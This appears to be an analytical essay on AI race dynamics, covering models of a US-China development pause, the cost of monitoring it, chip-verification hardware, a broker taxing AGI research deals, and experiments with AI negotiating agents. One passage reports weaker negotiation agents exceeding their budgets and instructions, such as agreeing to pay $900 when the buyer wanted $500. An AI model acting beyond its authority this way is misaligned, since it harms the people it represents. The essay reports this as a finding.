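Even a trusted auditor helps only if both countries think monitoring is worth the cost. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how the cost of monitoring limits the length of a pause, and offers the result as a test for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

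The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion of the leader's ideas. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If only the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

Suppose both countries pause but keep installing AI chips. Their computing power doubles every six months, which doubles their research capacity every year. Neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But a breakout, meaning a secret return to full-speed development, would go faster the later it began. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke out at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it waited a year, and 5.74 months if it waited two. This is also the leader's response window, the time it has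 to act on a breakout before the follower overtakes it.

In Gan's main example, the leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both make the same choice. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each country's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance.

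A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time. If monitors find the breakout within the response window, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. If *q* is the probability of finding it in time, a breakout is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. Pausing is worth 2.5, so breaking out is no better than pausing once *q* reaches about 32%, and monitoring can deter a breakout even if it would probably miss it.

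If monitors would detect a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the window is *w* months long, then

*q* = 1 − e^(−*mw*).

Reaching 32% requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, so monitoring has to become more intensive as the window shrinks. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

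| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months long, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the countries could still deter a breakout, but each would rather race than pay for it.

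In Gan's model, ending the pause that early would greatly increase the risk of a global catastrophe. The simulated risk is 80% if both countries race at full speed. A one-year mutual pause with continued safety research lowers it to 27%, a two-year pause to 7% and a three-year pause to 2.3%. These results assume that the first country to finish developing advanced AI also ends the danger from the other's programme. If that programme remains dangerous, the risk is 99% in a race and still 79% with a two-year pause.

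### What cheaper monitoring would buy

Gan's example lasts longer or shorter under other assumptions:

| Change to the example | The pause can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
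| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader would gain 55% of the control in a race | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | It cannot start |

Equal safety research by both countries makes a mutual pause less dangerous but leaves a breakout as risky as before, so each country has more reason to pause and less reason to cheat. Inspectors already checking the pause might be able to check the safety research for little extra money. The benefit would remain as long as monitoring costs rose by less than 27%.

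The limit of 31.8 months comes instead from the scheduled end of Gan's pause at 36 months. From month 31.8, the follower can no longer catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so the game no longer applies. A smaller saving would be enough to reach month 31.8. The response window is then about 4.2 months, which the countries could afford to guard if monitoring cost about 40% less than in the main example.

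Gan does not say whether AI would make monitoring 40% cheaper, and nobody has measured it. AI could save an auditor a lot on reading records but less on counting chips, guarding data centres or making secure hardware. If reading records made up half the cost, AI would have to make it about 80% cheaper to cut the total by 40%.

Cheaper monitoring would also let the countries buy more of it. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring they would pay for gives a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. Halving the cost would raise this to 74%, and reaching 90% would require the cost to fall by about 70%. A government that expected a successful breakout to end its independence might insist on a chance near 90%, even though 32% is enough to deter a rival under the model's payoffs.

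### How far to trust the dates

The dates are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the other payoffs and the cost of monitoring are also assumptions. These numbers determine when monitoring becomes too expensive, but the basic mechanism depends less on them. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a breakout becomes faster.

It also remains an equilibrium for both countries to race, even after they have signed the agreement and paid for the monitoring. Cheaper monitoring makes a successful pause possible, but each country still needs a reason to expect the other to hold back.

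Some of Gan's variations are less encouraging than the main example, in which governments see milder dangers than those in the AI Futures Project scenario behind the model. If a race at the start of the pause carried that scenario's 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that discovered the follower had broken the pause would do better to keep waiting than to race too. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original cost of monitoring, the pause can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

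If a race carries a smaller risk, 28%, the threat to restart it is credible from the beginning, but the countries gain too little from a pause to pay for much monitoring. The agreement lasts 0.1 months, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower breaks out and overtakes a leader that keeps waiting. But after the scheduled restart, the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6. If only the final winner mattered, the follower would gain nothing by breaking out. The model fits a world in which a country could use a temporary lead immediately, for example to attack its rival's computer systems.

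In reality, neither government would know its response window to a tenth of a month. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out that nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and time their visits accordingly. No comparable science exists for predicting AI progress. A cautious government would therefore plan for the shortest plausible window, which would make monitoring more expensive from the start.

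Gan acknowledges another omission, false alarms. Suppose an AI auditor had a 1% chance each month of wrongly accusing each country. Over a 36-month pause, the chance of at least one false accusation would be slightly above 50%. If every accusation led the other side to restart, the auditor's errors would probably end the pause. The countries would need a way to check accusations, but checking would use up part of the response window.

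Since growth in computing power drives the clock, the countries could also slow it by limiting that growth. Aarne and Petrie note that governments could cap the total computing power in data centres by tracking the supply of chips, without any special hardware. This would be a much larger sacrifice than pausing research, because it would also stop companies from adding computing power to serve more customers.

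### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the damage that monitoring can do to a country's security. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) treats that damage as the main obstacle to arms control and the budget for inspections as negligible beside the costs of arming and war.

In their model, one state might build weapons and another wants to check that it does not. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating. But they may also reveal where the inspected state is weak, and the inspecting state might then prefer to attack or build up its own forces instead of keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection deters cheating without giving the inspecting state a reason to break the agreement. Suppose deterring cheating requires a 60% chance of detection, but inspections that achieve more than 50% would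 reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. Then no level of inspection works, even though both states would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

Without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal is always possible in their model, even if one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect inspections, the slower state would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than without an agreement, so both might as well save the cost of arming. Gan's less hopeful result depends on faster detection costing the countries more.

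Coe and Vaynman support their argument with cases from the past century. By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The resulting uncertainty contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted broad inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which their spies could count without inspections.

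AI is harder to monitor than warships because, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note, computations leave no physical trace for a visiting inspector to find. To check what the chips have done, inspectors have to get closer to secret information. States may also want to limit military competition in a technology without giving up its civilian benefits, a difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*.

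In Gan's model, a pause could survive only a small added security loss from exposure to inspectors. At the start of the pause, after paying for monitoring, each country is 0.64 better off than in a race, so a larger loss to each would prevent the pause from starting. A loss of 0.3, a fifth of the original gain from pausing, would make the pause no longer worthwhile after about 12 months instead of 18.9.

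Leaks of research would do further damage. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas pass from the leader to the follower lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If inspectors took the leader's methods home, the follower would catch up sooner, and the leader would have less time to respond to a breakout.

### Ways to reveal less

An AI auditor could partly solve the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, by raising the chance of detecting cheating without telling the rival much else. In the example above, if the auditor could reach a 70% chance of detection before revealing enough to make an attack worthwhile, an agreement would be possible at any chance of detection between 60% and 70%. But this works only if the inspected country is convinced that the auditor will keep its secrets. Iraq obstructed inspections because of what it believed the United States would do with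 the results.

Another answer is to keep military computing away from the places that need inspection. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, but they argue that inspections are less threatening when a site holds few other secrets. For instance, a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs might require inspecting a few large reactors and processing plants, while a ban on turning this material into weapons could require access to many military bases. By the same reasoning, countries could confine advanced AI development to civilian data centres, where an auditor could examine everything, and keep their military systems elsewhere.

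The rival would then worry about what was happening in the military data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe a promising way to reassure it. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but only slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run finished language models, but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections, but would not have to see the code. An army could therefore keep its uses of AI secret, but not the location or number of its chips. The countries would have to revise the limits as training methods changed.

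Some sensitive work will need powerful chips with fast connections. For this work, Aarne and Petrie suggest using the proposed hardware to verify a narrow claim. For example, a biology laboratory handling dangerous data might show that its chips were doing ordinary analysis rather than training a powerful model, without revealing what it was studying. The laboratory would also need safeguards to stop the data from being processed elsewhere.

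### Agreements that are easy to leave

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two ways to use their hardware. In a verification agreement, the chips only provide proof of the computations they have run. In a ruleset agreement, they also block prohibited computations, and changing the rules requires digital signatures from all or most of the member states.

An agreement that relies only on verification could collapse suddenly, because each country would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could switch them to prohibited work as soon as it decided to leave. The race might then be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement had prevented. Under a ruleset, a country that wanted to leave openly would have to replace its chips gradually, which would give the others time to react.

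Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that verification agreements would probably be more stable. If one country can return to full speed immediately, the other can too, so leaving first brings little advantage. Under a ruleset, a country that secretly found a way around the restrictions could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

In Gan's model, a country that openly left the pause would get only the 1.0 it gets from a race, as long as its rival restarted at once. But if the rival took two months to restart, perhaps because it first had to remove the restrictions from its own chips, the pause could hold only until month 10.9. A ruleset could still be better if it slowed a breakout more than it delayed the rival's response.

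Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse put more weight on prevention. They argue that punishment may be useless if a violation has already caused a catastrophe, so the hardware should block prohibited work. Aarne and Petrie accept that verification alone would be dangerous if a country could win within hours of breaking the rules, but in April 2025 they did not find this very plausible. Rulesets are also limited in practice because a chip would have to detect dangerous work from technical information alone, and the danger often lies in how people use the results.

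### How ready verification is

Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research before anyone could use them. They were more hopeful about what governments could achieve with enough political will, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The table combines their estimates with the assessment of cryptographic proofs by Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse:

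| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could begin immediately if countries grant access |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Strong precedents exist |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Chips with a built-in verification processor | One version could probably be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years |
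| Repeating a sample of declared computations | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| AI systems that check confidential data | Depends on favourable advances in AI |
| Cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing else | Too expensive in June 2025 for all but narrow uses |

The two-year estimate covers designing and testing one version of the processor, but not gaining a rival's trust in it. Aarne and Petrie expect the earliest versions to be improvised, and think existing commercial designs are often too insecure for an agreement between rival states. They believe countries could introduce a basic system relatively quickly and make it highly reliable given enough time. Developers could build on the tamper-resistant enclosures that manufacturers have used for more than 20 years to protect specialised security chips. Ammann helped write the proposal for the new hardware, so her confidence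 in it is not independent.

Scher and Thiergart note that the science of testing AI models is at an early stage, so even an auditor with perfect access to a model might be unable to establish whether it is safe. The auditor could more easily confirm that a country had kept its training runs below an agreed size.

AI has advanced a great deal since these assessments, and the software for reading and checking records has probably improved faster than the secure hardware it would run on. In November 2026, Gan still treated the technical effectiveness of AI monitoring as an open question. If the two countries had to pause soon, they would rely mainly on people entering each other's data centres. AI would reduce the cost of these visits less than the cost of other forms of monitoring, and Coe and Vaynman's objection applies most strongly to them.

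## Brokered cooperation that speeds up development

AI that makes it easier to negotiate a pause will also make other deals easier. Two AI companies could use their delegates and a mediator to pool computing power, exchange data or combine their research, and both would develop AGI sooner. Such a deal could benefit each company while increasing the danger to everyone, including the companies themselves.

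In the preprint *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a broker that arranges cooperation between rival companies, charges a fee for each deal and spends the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A Pigouvian fee, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm that an activity does to others, which in this case is that rivals deploy AGI earlier. Kapelko borrows the explanation for why rivals would deploy AGI before it is safe.

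### Why rivals may deploy at an expected loss

That account comes from Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*. Two rivals can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the race. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader gets its full value, *V*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each rival *D*. In the strictest version of the model, the follower gets no share of *V*. The expected payoffs are

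Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. Leading is better than following if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader expects a profit only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. At a value of 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 20.

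Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently. A state that refrains from a first strike can avoid the war, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. In the AGI model, a rival that holds back gets no protection from the other's mistake.

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged. But the payoffs leave more room for agreement than that. If neither rival deploys, neither loses anything. If both try to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, a rival's expected payoffs are:

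| Value of AGI | Deploys alone | Lets the other deploy | Both try to deploy | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −10 | −20 | −15 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | −20 | −5 | 0 |
| 70 | 26 | −20 | 3 | 0 |

When the value of AGI is 25, the rivals are in a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will too, so a trusted auditor or mediator could help. At 50, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and need a penalty for cheating. At 70, both expect to gain even if both try to deploy, though other people might still lose. The trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma at 37.5, so a research deal that raised the value of AGI from 35 to 38.5 would make a pause harder to sustain.

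Rivals have a further reason to hurry if each thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a company believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. With the numbers above, it would rather deploy first even if AGI were worth almost nothing, because its rival's deployment would be more likely to end in catastrophe. Tan notes that the leaders of several AI companies have used this reasoning to justify competing. An auditor could help by showing each company how careful the other is, provided the two are more alike than they think.

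Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. One is a deposit that a company forfeits if it deploys AGI without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to remove the suicide region completely, which Tan admits nobody could afford if *D* is the cost of global ruin. Another remedy is to share the prize. In the example, promising the follower 40% of the value would raise the value at which leading beats following from 12.5 to 62.5, which is also where deployment starts to benefit the two rivals combined.

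### How a deal brings deployment closer

In Kapelko's model, a deal raises the value of both companies' AGI programmes. The total gain is a fixed proportion of the programmes' combined value, and the companies split it equally. If two companies with equally valuable programmes make a deal worth 10%, the value of each programme rises by 10%.

Suppose that each value would otherwise grow by 20% a year, ignoring randomness, and that each company deploys when its value reaches a fixed threshold. The deal brings deployment forward by

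ln(1.1) / 0.2 ≈ 0.48 years,

or nearly six months. Those are months that safety researchers lose. In Tan's model, which Kapelko adopts, the chance that AGI is unsafe after τ years of research is e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed at which researchers learn to make it safe. If λ is 0.2 and deployment was five years away, the deal raises the chance of catastrophe from 36.8% to 40.5%.

The formula in Kapelko gives a saving of 2(*k* − 1)/μ, where *k* is the multiplier and μ is the growth rate. With these numbers, the saving is one year. The formula appears to add the two companies' savings together, but both companies save the same months, so if each is ready six months early, the world gets AGI six months early rather than a year.

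The threshold isn't fixed either. In Tan's model, leading beats following when *V* is above *I*/π. With less time for safety research, π is lower, so the threshold is higher and the companies take longer to reach it. Allowing for this, the deal in the example brings deployment forward by about 0.30 years and raises the risk to 39.0%. The paper therefore gets the direction of the effect right but overstates the acceleration by a factor of about three.

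The same kind of deal also brings unequal companies closer together. If their values are 100 and 50, the deal adds 7.5 to each. The leader reaches its threshold 0.36 years sooner and the laggard 0.70 years sooner, so the gap shrinks from about 3.5 years to 3.1. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead gives the leader less room for precautions.

### What the fee can repair

Kapelko sets the fee for a deal at the expected damage it adds, which the paper calculates as

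λe^(−λτ) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/μ.

In the example this is about 7.4% of *D*, twice the 3.7% implied by the rise in risk from 36.8% to 40.5%. The amount happens to be about right if *D* is the loss to each company, as in Tan's model, because two companies would suffer it. It is far too low if the catastrophe also kills everyone else. Kapelko accepts that there is no agreed way to measure *D* and compares the problem to estimating the social cost of carbon emissions.

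A fee of the right size would discourage deals that do more harm than good, but it wouldn't by itself undo the harm from deals that go ahead. To bring the risk back down to 36.8%, the fee would have to speed up safety research by about 11% for the remaining four and a half years. That depends on what researchers can do with the money, and a fee set to match the damage won't necessarily speed up research enough to reverse it.

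The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the fund eventually eliminates the suicide region. However, if the winner takes everything, the region disappears only when AGI is certain to be safe. Even if the follower would keep a tenth of the value, the chance of catastrophe in the paper's example has to fall to 1.25% before the region disappears. The broker would have to pay for research that almost solved the safety problem, and doubling the number of deals would shorten the time this takes by only about 29%.

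### When safety research raises capabilities

The remedy fails if too much of the research it funds also makes AI more capable. Work on how models reason, for example, may help developers both find dangerous behaviour and build better models. Kapelko calculates the largest share of the funding that can end up advancing capabilities before the fund loses its race against the leading company. Above that limit, arranging more deals doesn't help, because each one speeds up development more than it improves safety.

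The limit on leakage falls as deployment approaches. Suppose that a given sum raises the speed of safety learning by as much as it would raise the growth rate of capabilities if researchers spent it on those instead. With the five years of research and the 1.25% target used above, the limit is about 61% when the leading company's value still has to quadruple, and about 17% when that value has only 20% left to grow.

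Kapelko wants the broker to fund only projects whose measured results correlate weakly with general capability. The measure comes from research on whether safety benchmarks track safety or just reward better AI models. But a low correlation between test scores does not show how much a discovery will speed up development, and Kapelko assumes that the correlation equals the share of money that leaks into capability development. Kapelko concedes that some leakage is probably unavoidable.

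Kapelko defends the proposal by pointing out that existing funders of alignment research do not screen for leakage either, so the broker would do no worse than they do. Unlike those funders, however, the broker would also arrange deals that speed up development. Kapelko assumes that companies would not cooperate on development without the broker, so the broker would cause the acceleration that it collects money to offset.

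The proof has a similar gap. It compares how long the fund needs to make AGI safe with how long the leading company needs to reach its deployment threshold, but its calculation of the company's time leaves out the jumps in value from deals. A company whose value grows 20% a year needs 6.9 years to quadruple it. If one deal a year also raises its value by 10%, it needs only 4.7 years.

This matters most when there are many deals. The stricter version of the model counts safety learning as it accumulates. In that version, the fund's waiting time falls with the square root of the number of deals, while leakage shortens the leading company's time roughly in proportion to the number of deals. Kapelko therefore finds that a very busy broker is counterproductive whenever any research leaks. Once the calculation includes the jumps, it is counterproductive even if nothing leaks.

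### Cheap deals without the broker

Kapelko's fee is voluntary, because no authority can force the United States and China to pay it. Companies will use the broker only if the fee is lower than the cost of arranging a deal themselves. That cost includes finding complementary assets, agreeing who owns the results, drafting contracts and checking compliance.

AI negotiation tools would make it cheaper for companies to arrange deals without a broker. Suppose a deal is worth a total of 20 to two companies, the broker charges 6, and a direct deal costs 12 to arrange. The companies keep 14 if they use the broker and 8 if they don't. If AI delegates cut the cost of a direct deal to 4, the companies keep 16 by going around the broker. Development then speeds up, but no fee goes to safety research. As negotiation tools improve, the highest fee that a voluntary broker can charge falls, while the damage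 the fee is meant to cover stays the same.

The broker could refuse to work again with a company that bypassed it. Kapelko shows that this threat works if future deals are valuable, but assumes that an excluded company loses all of them. A company with good negotiation tools could keep making deals without the broker.

It is unclear how expensive direct deals are now. Kapelko claims that they are expensive, citing *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). That paper also mentions a 2025 pilot in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models. So rivals can sometimes cooperate without a broker, though exchanging safety tests is probably much easier than exchanging valuable research.

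Control of the broker is another weak point. Under Kapelko's proposal, participants would vote on the fee and on which research to fund, and could delegate their votes to experts. Companies would therefore help set the fee they pay, and would have an interest in keeping it low and in funding research that also improved their products. Publishing every decision would expose this conflict of interest but not remove it. Competition authorities might also object to a group of leading developers that can exclude others from its deals.

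A compulsory fee on research deals between leading companies would be harder to avoid, at least within one country, and would make more sense if such deals were going to happen anyway. But it would need a coercive regulator, and Kapelko designed the proposal to work without one.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Cooperation on technology can also reduce racing if one side gives something up. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from 2022, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model such a pact between two states. The leader keeps working towards a transformative breakthrough and gives the laggard an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The laggard stops its own research. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

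Discoveries in the model bring economic benefits, and the two states split the benefit of any knowledge they both have. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. The pact gives the laggard a growing stock of technology at no cost and guarantees that the leader reaches the breakthrough first. If both states would otherwise have done research, the pact also halves the expected number of accidents.

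The pact removes a competitor that might have got lucky and reached the breakthrough sooner, without slowing the leader down. It should also reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but the model doesn't treat the level of caution as a separate choice, so it can't show how much safer the leader would become.

Whether the pact holds depends on the gap between the states and on how valuable ordinary discoveries are:

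- When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, with or without a deal.
- When they are worth a moderate amount, the pact may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.
- When they are worth a great deal, both states race whatever the gap.

In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples of the middle case, the pact works when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake. If the leader is three or more ahead, it doesn't fear the laggard enough to share anything.

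Surprisingly, high stakes can help the pact succeed. In the same example, the laggard's loss per period from losing the race is four times the leader's gain from winning it. If the loss only equals the gain, the pact fails at every gap. The laggard would now accept it, but the leader has less to fear from defeat and prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

The leader could offer money instead of sharing knowledge, but the laggard would then fall further behind with every discovery the leader made, until the leader could stop paying without fear of a race. A laggard that foresees this would resume research before that point. The leader, foreseeing that, would stop paying even earlier, so the deal can fail from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. In other cases payments work and sharing knowledge does not, so a mediator would have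 to consider both.

The pact can hold even when monitoring is poor. Stafford and Trager find versions that work when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, and others that work when the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. But they examine these problems separately, and two secretive rivals would face both.

Their historical parallel is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of these states were close to being able to build a bomb and refused to accept a treaty that offered them nothing in return. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Security guarantees also helped keep that number low. Historians disagree about how far the United States intended the treaty as a technology bargain,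 and some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance became more likely to seek weapons.

A similar side effect could be worse with AI, because there may be no clear line between ordinary research and research that leads to a breakthrough. Under the pact, the laggard receives the knowledge that a transformative system would build on, so if the pact collapses, the race restarts with both rivals more advanced than before. The model also assumes that each new discovery is equally likely to be the breakthrough, however far research has come. The middle case requires that likelihood to be low. If governments came to believe that the next discovery would be decisive, the pact would be harder to sustain, as cooperation is in Abraham and colleagues' model.

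### Alliances and the rivals they leave out

Rivals may stop racing each other by joining forces against a common competitor. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers an extreme case in which Western countries merge their AGI development into a single project. This would reduce racing between Western companies, but possibly not by much, because regulation could restrain them without a merger and they sometimes compete to look safer than one another.

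The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A combined project could use all the West's computing power and build up a larger lead, which it could later use to take more time over safety. But China might centralise its own development, try harder to steal the Western system or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Pausing would also be politically harder for a project set up to beat China. Forethought calls the net effect unclear, but its tentative best guess is that US–Chinese racing "would probably intensify".

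In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a merger between allies can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on how outsiders respond. Suppose two allied companies have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, an outsider has 0.7, and each would find a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The top two are 0.1 apart, so the risk of disaster is 90%. If the allies merge, the lead grows to 0.3 and the risk falls to 70%. If pooling their resources also raises their capability to 1.2, the risk falls to 50%. But if the outsider then forms its own alliance and reaches 1.0, the risk rises to 80%, and if it reaches 1.15, the risk is 95%, higher than before the merger.

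*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more optimistic about a project led by the United States and its allies. These countries make nearly all of the most advanced chips and have a clear lead in talent, so according to the paper, a joint project should have time for thorough safety testing. This depends on the lead lasting. The paper also describes a possible split in which the United States excludes its allies, and they withhold resources from the American project and start their own. This would slow the American project relative to China. The threat may be limited, because East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

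Katzke and Futerman describe a similar plan, in which a coalition of democracies develops ASI first to protect itself from authoritarian states. Their warning that a nuclear-armed rival might attack a national project also applies to a coalition's project. They favour cooperation that includes China.

Negotiation tools would probably help alliances within each bloc more than deals between blocs. They can make it easier to find terms and draft contracts, but they can't remove the export controls and investment restrictions that keep American and Chinese developers apart. Kapelko acknowledges that joint research between the two countries would almost certainly not get the many levels of approval it would need. Scientists' choices of whom to work with and cite already follow similar lines. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that Britain and Germany are integrating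 with the United States but not with China, while a broad group of other countries is converging only towards China. These links are between researchers, so they are better evidence of where future partners might come from than of whether their governments will race.

The terms of an alliance matter as well as its membership. An outsider has a chance to catch up if the allies agree to slow down together, and a reason to hurry if they pool their research. The allies could offset this by offering the outsider older technology in return for restraint, as in Stafford and Trager's pact. But in Stafford and Trager's example, a leader two discoveries ahead would make that offer, and an alliance that increased the lead to three would no longer have any reason to.

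## Negotiations in which one side has the better AI

A company or country that leads in AI development will often have better negotiating tools. When it proposes a pause to a rival, or offers technology in return for restraint, its AI delegate may argue more persuasively, judge the rival's position more accurately and win a larger share of the gains. The rival may not realise what it has given up. Researchers have started to measure these effects, so far mostly in sales of everyday goods.

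### Strong models against weak ones

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings. Anthropic's model, Claude, first asked each employee what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents posted offers and haggled without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

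Anthropic ran three more versions of the market with the same people and goods, in which the trades did not count. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Employees completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. The price estimates cover only completed sales, so they may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was also better at finding good opportunities.

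Employees did not seem to notice when they had the weaker model. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, but this sample is too small to settle the question. Even if 60% of people really preferred the Opus results, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant difference only about 15% of the time. The fairness ratings are better evidence, although someone who overpays by $2.45 might still reasonably call the price fair.

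Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested a wider range of models but involved no human buyers or sellers, so their experiment cannot show whether a losing side would notice. Nine models bargained with one another over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. To measure the effect of unequal skill, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak ones, and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed:

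| Pairing | Average price, compared with two strong models |
|---|---|
| Weak buyer, strong seller | 1.1% to 2.1% higher |
| Strong buyer, weak seller | 6.9% to 14.1% lower |

A weak seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than the price does, because the seller still has to cover the wholesale cost. Houses also dominate these averages, since the average payment was more than $1.4 million. The gap between the models was wide, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025.

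Weak models also broke their instructions more often. The smaller Qwen model agreed to pay more than its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. For a government, an agent that exceeded its authority would be more dangerous than one that got slightly worse terms.

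OpenAI's o3 was the best at defending its price as a seller, but it closed fewer deals than most models, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the largest total profits. In talks about a pause in AI development, a delegate that bargains too hard could prevent a deal and leave both sides racing.

Two other experiments complicate the idea that a better model wins better terms. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), more capable models tended to reach balanced deals, and using one as the buyer did not necessarily increase the buyer's share. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time it had. Most models ignored this leverage, and they tended to concede more when they had the stronger position. That would be a serious flaw in a delegate negotiating a pause, because what each side can demand depends largely on how it would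 fare without a deal.

### When both sides use the same model

An MIT-led competition shows how much can depend on instructions alone. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, in which people around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on the same model. In more than 180,000 negotiations, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job.

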